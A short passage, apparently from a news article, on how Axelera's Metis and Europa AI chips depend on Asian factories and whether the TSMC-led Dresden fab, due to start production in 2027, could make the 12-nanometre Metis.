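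Axelera reduces Europe's dependence on American chip designers, but most of its dependence on Asian factories remains. Axelera's older chip, Metis, could eventually be made in Europe. TSMC and three European partners are building a factory in Dresden that should start production in 2027 and is meant to include the 12-nanometre generation Metis uses. Axelera doesn't appear to have announced plans to move Metis there, and the factory won't be able to make the 5-nanometre Europa chip.
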